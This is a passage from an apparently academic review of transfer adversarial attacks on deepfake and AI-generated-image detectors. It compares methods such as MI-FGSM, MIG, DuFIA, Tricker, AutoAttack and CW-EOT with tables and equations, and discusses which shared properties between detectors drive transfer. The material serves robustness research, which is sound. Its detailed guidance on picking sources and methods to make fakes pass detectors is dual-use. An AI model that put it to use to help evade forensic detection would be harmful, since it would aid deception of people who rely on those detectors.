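| Method | What it adds | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | nothing | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
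| MI-FGSM | momentum | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| FIA | weights on intermediate features | 71.2 | 12.6 | 39.4 |
| MIG | gradients averaged along a path | 69.0 | 24.8 | 48.4 |
| DIM | random resizing and padding | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | gradients averaged over nearby images | 70.8 | 31.9 | 54.6 |
| MuMoDIG | several paths instead of one | 87.4 | 45.4 | 73.0 |
| SSM | random changes to the frequency spectrum | 88.8 | 50.7 | 75.6 |

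Newer methods are not always better. AI-FGTM, published after MI-FGSM, averaged 31.5%, less than MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out strong older baselines.

### The path of the optimisation

Where I-FGSM uses only the latest gradient, MI-FGSM keeps a running total:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^n, y_{\text{true}})}{\|\nabla_x J(x^n, y_{\text{true}})\|_1}, \qquad x^{n+1} = x^n + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{n+1}).$$

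Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total is kept. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and the normalised gradient at one pixel is 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. The running total is 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up every time. The alternation probably reflects fine detail in the source network's loss surface, which another network may not share.

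VMI-FGSM goes further with a correction called variance tuning, the difference between the average gradient in a neighbourhood of the image and the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla J(x')\big] - \nabla J(x).$$

The attack adds $V(x)$ to $\nabla J(x)$. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the two $\nabla J(x)$ terms cancel, leaving the average gradient over the neighbourhood. The attack therefore behaves as if the source had a smoother loss surface, and the bounds on transfer are more favourable for smoother surfaces.

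MIG averages gradients along the straight line from a black image $b$ to the image $x$. For pixel $i$ and network output $f$, this integrated gradient is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \xi(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\xi.$$

Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIG-COW* that the averaged gradient should transfer well because it depends only on the function a network computes, not on the network's internal design. But the ordinary gradient has the same property, so any advantage must come from the averaging.

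Seo and colleagues tested these methods on deepfake detectors, using 1,403 generated images and limiting changes to about five brightness levels. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates, then tested the altered images on a vision transformer and a DenseNet variant based on the frequency spectrum. Their own method, MIG-COW, adds a component on which the surrogates' gradients disagree. In a second run, they added a vision transformer to the surrogates. The table gives success rates in per cent.

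| Attack | Two CNN surrogates | Unseen detectors | Unseen detectors, transformer surrogate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.31 | 4.02 | 4.87 |
| MI-FGSM | 91.00 | 6.26 | 7.59 |
| MIG | 93.48 | 6.77 | 5.35 |
| MIG-COW | 99.96 | 7.16 | 5.60 |

Momentum increased transfer by two or three points, and the other additions increased it by less than one point or reduced it. The transformer added as a surrogate had recognised only about 70% of the fakes before any attack, and Seo and colleagues conclude that weak surrogates can make an attack worse. Even these small rates may overstate transfer, because the researchers report checking beforehand that the two CNN surrogates caught every fake, but report no such check for the unseen detectors.

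The PGD baseline also looks weak, because its white-box success rate was only 58% and PGD's is usually far higher. Each step was apparently one twenty-fifth of the budget, so a pixel could reach its limit only if all 25 steps moved it in the same direction. Momentum, which MI-FGSM uses, makes that more likely. Although both attacks had the same budget, PGD's images stayed closer to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.930 against 0.910 for MI-FGSM.

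### Exact pixel alignment

A perturbation may work only if every pixel reaches the network in exactly the expected place. DIM, the input-diversity method, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. Expectation over transformation states the aim more generally:

$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[F_y(t(x))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

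where $x_0$ is the starting image, $T$ is a set of transformations and $F_y$ is the detector's probability for the class the attacker wants. The attacker estimates the average from a few random transformations at each step.

Alignment matters a lot for deepfake videos, because a detector first finds and crops the face, and not all detectors crop it the same way. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) attacked four detectors from the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public contest. Two were EfficientNet-B7 networks, entered by Selim and NTech Lab, that used different face finders. The other two, an Xception and an EfficientNet-B3, came from Team WM and shared a face finder. The transformations were shifts, added noise, and shrinking followed by enlargement.

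Neekhara and colleagues tried to reverse the labels of 100 fake and 100 real videos. The table shows each attack's average percentage success rate on the three detectors it had not used, with the largest pixel change, in brightness levels, in brackets.

| Source detector | Plain attack | With transformations | One pattern for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (NTech Lab) | 70.0 (3.3) | 82.5 (4.6) | 83.7 (40) |
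| EfficientNet-B7 (Selim) | 51.7 (1.8) | 74.5 (2.6) | 76.1 (40) |
| EfficientNet-B3 (Team WM) | 19.5 (1.3) | 43.0 (2.0) | 59.0 (40) |
| Xception (Team WM) | 12.5 (1.5) | 42.8 (4.6) | 52.8 (40) |
| Mean | 38.4 (2.0) | 60.7 (3.4) | 67.9 (40) |

The transformations raised average success by 22 points, the largest gain from any of these methods on forensic detectors. They also raised the average distortion by about 75%, and tripled it for the Xception. Neekhara and colleagues did not run the plain attack at the higher distortion, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the added distortion.

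Team WM's two detectors, which share a face finder, partly test the alignment explanation. If the transformations helped only by compensating for different crops, they should help least between these two. Instead, success rose from 12% to 46% in one direction and from 22% to 47.5% in the other, more than the average gain. The two networks may still resize their crops differently. But an attack that must still work after shifts and noise also has to push the image further past the source network's decision boundary, and the increased-confidence attacks of Li and colleagues improved transfer through that alone.

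The four detectors also differ in architecture and training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of cropping. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* makes a similar criticism of earlier transfer studies, some of which covered only a few complete pipelines.

Averaging over shifts could even hurt an attack on finer traces. Suppose a linear detector weights four neighbouring pixels by +1, −1, +1 and −1 to pick up a camera's two-pixel pattern. A one-pixel shift reverses the sign of the weight on each pixel, so the gradients at the two positions average to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Deepfake detectors are probably less affected, because Neekhara and colleagues found that theirs responded mainly to the edges of the face, the eyes, the lips and the teeth, which are many pixels wide. Results on object classifiers hint at the same effect.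 The TIM method imitates averaging over shifts by blurring the gradient. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 31.1% on the seven undefended networks, slightly below momentum alone.

The last column of the table above comes from universal perturbations. The attacker trains a single pattern $\delta$ on many videos and adds it unchanged to every frame of any new one:

$$\min_\delta \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(F(t(x+\delta)), y)\big] + c\,\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

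$L$ is the cross-entropy for the class $y$ that the attacker wants, and $c$ penalises a strong pattern. Because $\delta$ is the same for every frame, it has to exploit something the detector does on nearly all of them. Neekhara and colleagues trained patterns on 100 separate videos, and these fooled the detector they were trained against every time.

The universal patterns transferred seven points better than the frame-by-frame attack with transformations, but their largest change was about twelve times as big, and Neekhara and colleagues acknowledge that they are easier to see. More distortion did not always help. The universal pattern succeeded 20% of the time when transferred from the Xception to the EfficientNet-B3, compared with 46% for the frame-by-frame attack. Testing a random pattern of the same strength would show how much of the universal attack's success comes simply from disturbing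 the image.

### Intermediate features and frequency bands

A network's middle layers compute features, and its last layers combine them into a decision. If networks share features more often than they share ways of combining them, an attack should aim at the middle. Let $h_k(x)$ be the $k$-th value in a chosen middle layer. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) gives each value a weight and maximises the weighted sum:

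$$L(x_{\text{adv}}) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, h_k(x_{\text{adv}}), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_k}.$$

By the chain rule, an ordinary gradient attack uses the same weights, but it recomputes them at every step, so they depend on how the source's last layers respond to the current attacked image. FIA computes them once, as an average over altered copies of the original image, and keeps them fixed.

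Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, adapted this to forensics in a method called DuFIA. It averages two sets of weights. The first comes from copies of the image at different brightnesses, from dark to full. The second comes from a copy with an altered frequency spectrum:

$$x^{(f)} = \text{IDCT}\big(M \odot \text{DCT}(x + \xi)\big).$$

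The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the IDCT turns the waves back into pixels. $M$ multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor around 1, and $\xi$ is random noise. SSM, the best method in the first table, alters images in essentially the same way. This is useful in forensics because real and generated images differ in their spectra and, as Zhu and colleagues show, different detectors are sensitive to different frequency bands. Changing the bands randomly should keep the weights from settling on the ones that matter most to the source detector. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) lists two frequency-based attacks, FPBA and S2I-FGSM, among the transfer attacks that are particularly threatening to deepfake detection.

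Zhu and colleagues built every attack on one detector, UnivFD, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives each detector's accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | FIA | DuFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (source) | 80.2 | 38.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| Corvi | 59.2 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
| Cozz | 67.7 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
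| DRCT | 76.7 | 41.1 | 51.7 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Rajan | 59.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| RINE | 86.1 | 42.2 | 38.6 | 39.9 | 37.7 |
| Mean of the five unseen | 69.9 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 46.0 |

All five unseen detectors were least accurate against DuFIA. Every attack used one surrogate and the same budget, and DuFIA's images were slightly closer to the originals than the others, at 33.42 dB against 32.48 dB for FIA, so the comparison was fair in these respects. But DuFIA's average gain over FIA was only 1.4 points, and its gain over the best baseline on each detector ranged from 0.1 to 2.8 points. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

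Zhu and colleagues also used weak baselines. Besides the three attacks in the table, they tried only FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. On object classifiers, FIA is barely better than momentum, while SSM is more than twice as good. A comparison with SSM alone would show whether the feature weights add anything to the frequency transformation. They did test the two sets of weights separately, but only on images from one generator, CycleGAN. Mean accuracy on the unseen detectors was 43.5% with FIA's weights, 40.3% with the brightness weights, 40.1% with the frequency weights and 39.3% with both.

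Accuracy has two other limitations as a measure of transfer. First, it counts real images as well as fakes, and the values far below 50% imply that the researchers attacked both, whereas a forger only needs fakes to pass as real. Second, it has little room to change when a detector is already close to guessing. The detectors Corvi and Rajan were under 60% accurate before any attack because they recognised few generators apart from latent diffusion models. On images from those models, Rajan was 99.5% accurate before DuFIA and still between 93.1% and 96.9% accurate after it, so the attack hardly transferred where this detector worked well.

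### Unseen image generators

Awad and colleagues' Tricker attack is a trained generator, so it can overfit to its training images as well as to the source detector. To separate these two effects, they trained one Tricker for every combination of four detectors and five image generators. They changed only the detector in the matched setting, and both the detector and the image generator that produced the fakes in the unmatched setting.

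In the matched setting, unseen detectors still caught an average of 68% of fakes. The large asymmetry between RINE and GramNet comes from the unmatched setting, so Tricker's success in transferring from RINE to GramNet doesn't depend on familiar images. The asymmetry between RINE and a detector called D³ was smaller. RINE caught 16.76% of the fakes altered to fool D³, and D³ caught 47.81% of those altered to fool RINE.

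Tricker usually worked on images from generators it had not trained on, as long as the detector stayed the same. The clearest exception was the detector D³, which still detected 42.58% of BigGAN images when Tricker had trained on the other four generators. The attack evidently transferred less well to new detectors than to new generators.

Awad and colleagues compared Tricker with MIG and MuMoDIG, which could each change a pixel by at most 16/255. Tricker has no per-pixel limit and only penalizes the overall difference. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look, and a lower score is better because it indicates a less visible change.

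| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Fakes still caught by unseen detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricker | 34.3 | 0.954 | 0.041 | 68.0 |
| MIG | 33.3 | 0.829 | 0.188 | 45.8 |
| MuMoDIG | 36.4 | 0.867 | 0.154 | 51.1 |

The two gradient attacks transferred better than Tricker but damaged the images more on most detectors. In the worst examples, Tricker left local flaws such as rings and dark spots, while the gradient attacks spread noise over the whole image. The damage also varied widely between sources, which the averages don't show. With RINE as the source, MIG's typical pixel change was 10.2 levels and Tricker's was 3.6. With GramNet as the source, MIG's was only 1.9, although the budget allowed 16.

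Low distortion may be one reason why MIG attacks built on GramNet transfer badly. Awad and colleagues report detailed results for attacked images that were then doubled in size, which by itself hardly affected detection. RINE detected 79.31% of these images when the attack was built on GramNet and 7.23% when it was built on D³. The D³ attack had changed the pixels about five times as much as the GramNet attack. Distortion cannot explain Tricker's asymmetry, however, because its attacks on GramNet distorted images more than its attacks on RINE but transferred far worse.

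None of these quality scores replaces a test with people, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such tests, evaluated an attack designed to transfer between object classifiers, using the smallest budget that worked for each image. The results still did not show that people would find the attacked images equivalent to real ones.

### Rankings on forensic detectors

MuMoDIG refines MIG, and on object classifiers it raised the average from 48.4% to 73.0%. On the detectors of Awad and colleagues, however, MIG transferred better at the same budget. Distortion may again be part of the reason, because MIG changed images by 7.2 levels on average and MuMoDIG by 5.7. Momentum added 15 points on object classifiers but about two in the tests by Seo and colleagues. In those by Zhu and colleagues, momentum did slightly worse than plain PGD on the unseen detectors, mostly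 because of DRCT.

Smaller budgets explain some of the shrinkage. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels, Zhu and colleagues eight and Seo and colleagues five. An attack that only just reaches the source's boundary gains little from a better direction. But MIG and MuMoDIG reversed order at 16 levels, so rankings from object recognition are an unreliable guide even at the same budget.

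An attacker could also change the source network instead of the method. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that benchmarks greatly underestimate transfer attacks because their source networks have no defences. Letting the attacker choose a defended source multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet. Demontis and colleagues likewise found that strongly regularised classifiers make better sources. Similarly, among the deepfake detectors that Neekhara and colleagues tested, the NTech Lab network was both the hardest to fool directly and the best source. It also produced the most distorted images in the plain attack, so a fair test would compare defended and undefended versions of one forensic detector as sources at equal distortion.

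## Which similarities between two detectors decide whether an attack transfers?

An attacker who cannot see the target can still choose a source network that probably resembles it. Two detectors may share an architecture, pretraining or training images, and most transfer experiments have changed more than one of these at once. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied them separately. Each kind of similarity increased transfer, but architecture mattered most for one of the two attacks and pretraining for the other.

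Researchers have also used attack transfer to measure how similar two networks are. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) sorted 69 image classifiers into ten clusters by how easily attacks transferred between them. This method measures overall similarity but does not identify the shared property responsible for it.

### Sixty detectors

Mamede and colleagues trained one detector for each combination of backbone, pretraining and training set. The six backbones were three CNNs (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three vision transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Half the detectors started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the other half from weights the researchers had trained to recognise faces.

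The fakes came from *DF40* (2024), a dataset made with 40 deepfake techniques. Four of the training sets contain one type of fake each: face swaps, reenactments (which transfer one person's expressions to another), wholly synthetic faces, or edited faces. The fifth set, ALL, combines the four. Every set uses the same real images, so the training data differs only in the fakes.

The researchers ran two attacks against each of 60 detectors. Each attack altered 2,000 fake images to fool that detector, within a budget of 8/255, and the researchers then tested the altered images on the other 59. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target detectors per attack, and in 870 of them both detectors were CNNs. The attacks fooled their source detectors 99.78% and 99.96% of the time on average, so low transfer rates are not due to attacks failing on the source.

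### AutoAttack and CW-EOT

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to test whether defended networks are as robust as claimed. It combines four attacks and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them works. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack tries random changes, using only the network's output scores. For all but one of 49 defended networks, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

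One version of PGD maximises the cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is almost certain of its answer. The other avoids this problem by using the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the network's raw score for the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. A detector that only separates real from fake has no third score, so anyone running AutoAttack on one must drop or modify this component.

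Nothing in AutoAttack's design favours transfer. Croce and Hein note that FAB returns images on or very close to the decision boundary, so a small change to the classifier is likely to undo the attack. Such images should also transfer poorly. The PGD components keep increasing the loss after the network misclassifies the image, so their images may lie further past the boundary.

CW-EOT combines the Carlini-Wagner attack with expectation over transformation, so its changes have to keep fooling the source detector after random transformations of the image.

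### Comparing like with like

Simple averages can make the effect of one shared property look like the effect of another. Suppose a researcher collects 20 pairs of off-the-shelf detectors, ten with the same backbone and ten with different backbones. Eight of the same-backbone pairs also share pretraining, but only two of the different-backbone pairs do. Suppose also that transfer depends only on pretraining, with attacks succeeding 30% of the time when the detectors share it and 10% when they do not.

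| | Same backbone | Different backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining | 30% (8 pairs) | 30% (2 pairs) |
| Different pretraining | 10% (2 pairs) | 10% (8 pairs) |
| Simple average | 26% | 14% |

The simple averages differ by 12 points, although the backbone has no effect. Comparing within each of the first two rows correctly gives a difference of zero.

Mamede and colleagues made this kind of comparison throughout. They divided the detector pairs into groups that were alike in the other measured properties, subtracted the mean success rate of the pairs that did not share the property from that of the pairs that did, and averaged the differences:

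$$d_h = \overline{\text{ASR}}_{h,\,\text{shared}} - \overline{\text{ASR}}_{h,\,\text{not shared}}, \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} d_h.$$

One group used to measure the effect of pretraining, for example, has an Xception trained on face swaps as the source and a ResNet-34 trained on edited faces as the target. In two of its four pairs, the source and target had the same pretraining, either ImageNet or face recognition, and in the other two they had different pretraining. Each kind of pretraining appears once as source and once as target in both sets of pairs, so if face-recognition pretraining made every target a fixed number of points easier to fool, that effect would cancel when one set is subtracted from the other. The researchers averaged the difference over 870 such groups.

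Because the experiment includes every combination of properties, simple averages would have given nearly the same answer for pretraining as the matched comparison. Under AutoAttack, the mean success rate was 12% within both kinds of pretraining, and 2% and 3% between them, a difference of about 9.5 points, compared with the matched estimate of 9.4. The choice of pairs matters much more for architecture family (CNN or transformer). Detectors with the same backbone always belong to the same family, so the researchers left those pairs out of the family comparison. They also left detectors trained on ALL out of the training-data comparison, because ALL includes each of the other sets.

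The 3,540 results per attack are not independent, because each detector takes part in 118 of them. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers removed one detector at a time, recalculated every effect and measured how much each one varied.

### The measured effects

The table gives the increase in attack success, in percentage points, when source and target share a property, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

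| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Architecture family | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |

All eight effects remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Some of the rankings are less certain, because the intervals for pretraining and training data overlap almost completely under CW-EOT, as do those for family and training data under AutoAttack. The main pattern held after the removal of all detectors with any one backbone or any one training set.

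Only 540 of the 3,540 pairs share a backbone. Given AutoAttack's overall mean of 7.2%, the backbone effect implies success rates of roughly 26% between detectors that share a backbone and 4% between those that don't. For CW-EOT, the rates are about 31% and 17%. Without a shared backbone, CW-EOT therefore transferred about four times as often as AutoAttack.

When two detectors have different backbones, attacks transfer little better if both are CNNs or both are transformers. In *ARMOR++*, attacks built on three CNNs mostly failed against a vision transformer, but the different backbones could explain this without any barrier between the two families, if attacks between different backbones usually fail anyway. The family comparison pools CNNs with transformers, so it does not show whether attacks transfer more easily among CNNs than among transformers.

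The pretraining effect supports the prediction that detectors inherit shared weaknesses, but shared weights can't be its main cause. In 750 of the 870 groups, the source and target have different backbones, so they cannot have started from the same weights. They share the pretraining task and its images instead. The comparison also includes some fine-tuning differences, since for most backbones the ImageNet and face-recognition versions used different optimiser settings, and for Xception they also used different image sizes.

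The effect of training data would probably be larger between two independent collections, because all the detectors here trained on the same real images. Shared fakes also mattered less in some cases than in others. CW-EOT attacks succeeded 24% to 34% of the time between detectors trained on ALL and those trained on face swaps, reenactments or synthetic faces. Between detectors trained on ALL and those trained on edited faces, the rate was only 13% to 14%, although ALL includes the edited faces too.

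The researchers compared transfer in each direction between transformers and CNNs, between detectors with the two kinds of pretraining, and between ALL and the single-type training sets, and found no consistent difference. The largest difference was under CW-EOT, where attacks transferred about six points better from face-pretrained detectors to ImageNet-pretrained ones than the reverse, but the confidence interval included zero (−1.3 to 13.2). Transfer between individual pairs can still be very one-sided, as it was for the early resizing detectors. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) similarly found that no architecture was consistently the best source for attacks on commercial cloud classifiers, although an earlier study had reported that attacks made on VGG networks transferred well to everything.

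### Why the order changes with the attack

Mamede and colleagues suggest that two detectors with the same backbone may have similar decision boundaries near an image, even if they were trained differently. Detectors with different architectures but the same training data may instead rely on the same fragile cues. AutoAttack and CW-EOT would then exploit different kinds of similarity. This is conjecture, because they did not measure the detectors' gradients or internal representations.

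Part of the change may reflect CW-EOT's higher success rate, which leaves more room for differences in percentage points. Sharing pretraining made success about five times as likely under AutoAttack (12% against 2% to 3%) but only about three times as likely under CW-EOT (27% and 33% within the two kinds of pretraining, against 6% and 12% between them). The pretraining effect thus grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio. More room for differences cannot explain why the backbone effect fell by 8.9 points from AutoAttack to CW-EOT while overall success rose by 12.3 points.

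Random transformations might make an attack depend less on the detector's backbone. A vision transformer divides an image into a fixed grid of patches, and a CNN samples its feature maps at fixed intervals, so a slight shift changes where the image's content falls on this grid. Averaging the gradient over such shifts could remove the parts that depend on the grid, and so on the backbone, while keeping those that depend on what the network has learned about faces.

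AutoAttack and CW-EOT also use different losses and search methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the transformations. Running the Carlini-Wagner attack with and without transformations on the same 60 detectors would isolate it. One could also add transformations to AutoAttack, since Croce and Hein have already run a PGD component of it with averaged gradients against networks that behave randomly.

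A similarity score based on transfer depends on the attack used to calculate it. Scores from AutoAttack would probably group these 60 detectors mainly by backbone, while scores from CW-EOT would probably group them mainly by pretraining and training data.

### Higher transfer among more similar detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* reports much higher transfer rates than either average from the 60-detector study. With a budget of 9/255, PGD fooled detectors other than the source 89.8% of the time. FGSM succeeded 56.5% of the time, and the frequency-based attack FPBA 59.9%.

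The choice of detectors probably explains much of the gap. The study used five: Xception, UCF, SPSL, SRM and RECCE. *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the toolkit the study drew on, lists all of them except RECCE as using an Xception backbone. So 12 of the 20 ordered pairs share a backbone, although the study treats all five detectors as different models. All five also trained on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. The attacks differ between the two studies too, so the comparison cannot show how many of the extra points come from similarity between detectors.

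PGD's success between different models fell from 89.8% to 66.7% when the attacked images came from another dataset, Celeb-DF. Only the test images changed, because both sides' detectors had still trained on FaceForensics++, although the study describes this as a test in which attacker and defender have different data. PGD also succeeded just 65.1% of the time on Celeb-DF when the source and target were apparently the same network, an attack that should nearly always work. Something other than a mismatch between networks must have lowered the rate, so the fall does not isolate the effect of training data on transfer.

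### The average source and the best source

A low average success rate can hide the fact that attacks made with different source detectors succeed on different images. In the following example, an attacker uses each of three source detectors to alter the same four fakes and tests every version on one target detector.

| Source | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
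| A | fooled | caught | caught | caught | 25% |
| B | fooled | fooled | caught | caught | 50% |
| C | caught | caught | fooled | caught | 25% |
| Best source for each image | fooled | fooled | fooled | caught | 75% |

Four of the 12 attempts work, so the sources succeed 33% of the time on average. The best single source succeeds 50% of the time. Choosing the best source for each image raises the success rate to 75%.

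AutoAttack applies the same principle to attacks on one network. It combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them works. This reduced accuracy to 18.50% on one defended network tested by Croce and Hein, compared with 20.44% for the best single attack.

For each target, Mamede and colleagues calculated the average success rate over all other sources and the rate for the best source. They then recalculated the best-source rate after excluding every source that had the target's backbone or its full set of training fakes. The table gives mean success rates in per cent.

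| Sources | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other 59 | 7.2 | 19.5 | – |
| Best of the other 59 for each image | 91.9 | 90.0 | 96.4 |
| Best for each image, strict rule | 29.7 | 62.6 | 64.5 |

Without the strict rule, even the most resistant target had a best-source rate of 63.06% when either attack could be used. The strict rule hurt AutoAttack much more than CW-EOT, as expected, since AutoAttack depends more on a shared backbone.

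High best-source rates are less surprising given the number of sources tried. If each of 59 sources had an independent 7.2% chance of success on an image, which is AutoAttack's average, the chance that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.928^{59}$, or about 99%. At CW-EOT's average of 19.5%, it would be almost exactly 100%. The actual rates are lower, at 91.9% for AutoAttack and 90.0% for CW-EOT, so successes must be somewhat concentrated on particular images or targets. CW-EOT's successes seem to overlap more, since its average is far higher than AutoAttack's but its best-source rate is slightly lower.

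In these calculations, the winning source is chosen after the target's outputs are known. An attacker without feedback must choose one version of each image in advance, so the best-source rate is an upper limit on what that attacker could achieve with these images. An attacker who can submit many versions and see which ones pass could reach that limit, but this is no longer the zero-knowledge setting. The strict rule leaves 40 sources for each target, so with two attacks there are up to 80 versions of each image.

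Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, studied attackers who can send a target classifier a few queries before choosing a source. They found that a transfer attack from a randomly picked source can do far worse than an attack that relies on queries throughout, but a few queries are enough to identify a good source. This corresponds to the 50% in the example, because the attacker chooses one source for the target rather than one for each image.

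The upper limit also applies only to these 60 sources and two attacks. Each altered image was made to fool only one source, and an image made to fool several detectors at once might succeed where all the single-source versions fail. The sources may also not have been the best available, because Mamede and colleagues kept the version of each detector that performed best on validation images. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that image classifiers from an earlier stage of training produced attacks that transferred better. It concludes that a source with the target's architecture and training procedure is not the worst case for a defender, although researchers had often assumed it was.

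Even under the strict rule, the attacker's sources have much in common with the target. Half of the 40 remaining sources share the target's pretraining, the most important similarity for CW-EOT. All 40 were trained on the same real images as the target, and when the target was trained on one type of fake, the sources trained on ALL had seen those fakes too. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate for an attacker whose detectors were developed independently of the target. Repeating the calculation with only the 20 sources that had the other kind of pretraining would come closer to that estimate.

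### Weak detectors and single training runs

Many of the 60 detectors were not very accurate. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing gives 50%. The mean AUC was 75.3% on the mixed fakes of FaceForensics++ and 62.6% on Celeb-DF. Detectors trained on one type of fake averaged 93.1% on that type, so most had learned what they were trained to do. But the vision transformer ViT-B/16, pretrained on faces and trained on face swaps, reached only 66% on face swaps and 51% on the mixed fakes.

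With detectors this weak, it matters whether the success rate includes fakes that the target had missed before the attack. If it did, AutoAttack's average could hardly be as low as 7.2%, so the low transfer rates look genuine. The high best-source rates are harder to interpret. A weak detector may catch a fake by only a narrow margin, and one of dozens of attempts is then likely to get the fake past it. Trying random changes of the same size equally often would show how much of the 96.4% depends on the attacks. The six detectors pretrained on ImageNet and trained on ALL had AUCs of 86% to 96% on the mixed fakes, so results for those six alone would be a better guide to detectors that people might use.

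The researchers trained each detector only once. Two runs of the same configuration can start from different random weights and so produce different attacks. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, two source networks that differed only in their starting weights gave the same transfer result for 82% of targeted attacks and 80% of untargeted ones. Agreement was only 14% and 27% on a measure restricted to non-zero results, so most of it apparently came from attacks that failed from both sources. Retraining could therefore considerably change the result for any single pair among the 3,540, though averages over hundreds of pairs should be less sensitive to the starting weights.

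Studies that train each configuration only once also can't test an attack made on one detector against a second, independently trained detector with the same backbone, pretraining and training data. That test would measure how well attacks transfer when every known property matches, and how much of the remaining failure comes from chance differences in training.

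## Do attacks transfer to current detectors of AI-generated images?

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 detector of generated images without looking inside it. They trained their own smaller network, a ResNet-18, built the attack on it and tried the altered images on the ResNet-50. The detector's AUC fell from about 95% to 22%. Guessing gives 50%, so the detector usually ranked a fake as more authentic than a real image. With full access to the detector, they lowered the AUC to 0.05%.

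Both networks were ResNets trained to recognise fakes on images from the same generator, ProGAN. Since then, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as the source of realistic fakes, and many detectors now work differently from that ResNet-50.

### Three kinds of detector

CNN detectors, such as the ResNet-50, learn their features from examples of real and generated images. A later detector, Corvi, removes the downsampling at the start of the network, which preserves fine detail.

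Other detectors use a large pretrained encoder, most often CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. UnivFD leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a single linear layer on its features. Only that layer depends on the fakes in the training set, so UnivFD tends to work better on images from generators it wasn't trained on.

Reconstruction-based detectors pass an image through part or all of a generative model and measure how much it changes. A latent diffusion model creates a compressed representation, then decodes it into pixels with an autoencoder. That autoencoder usually compresses and restores the model's own images more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. AEROBLADE compares this error with a threshold and needs no training, while DIRE runs the image through the whole diffusion process and trains a classifier on the differences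 between the original and the reconstruction.

### Transfer between CNN and CLIP-based detectors

*RAID* tested whether PGD attacks transfer between four CNN detectors and three based on CLIP. The CNNs were a retrained ResNet-50, Corvi, a ConvNeXt, and a network that examines patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The CLIP-based detectors were UnivFD, RINE and DRCT-CLIP. Four text-to-image diffusion models generated the fake images.

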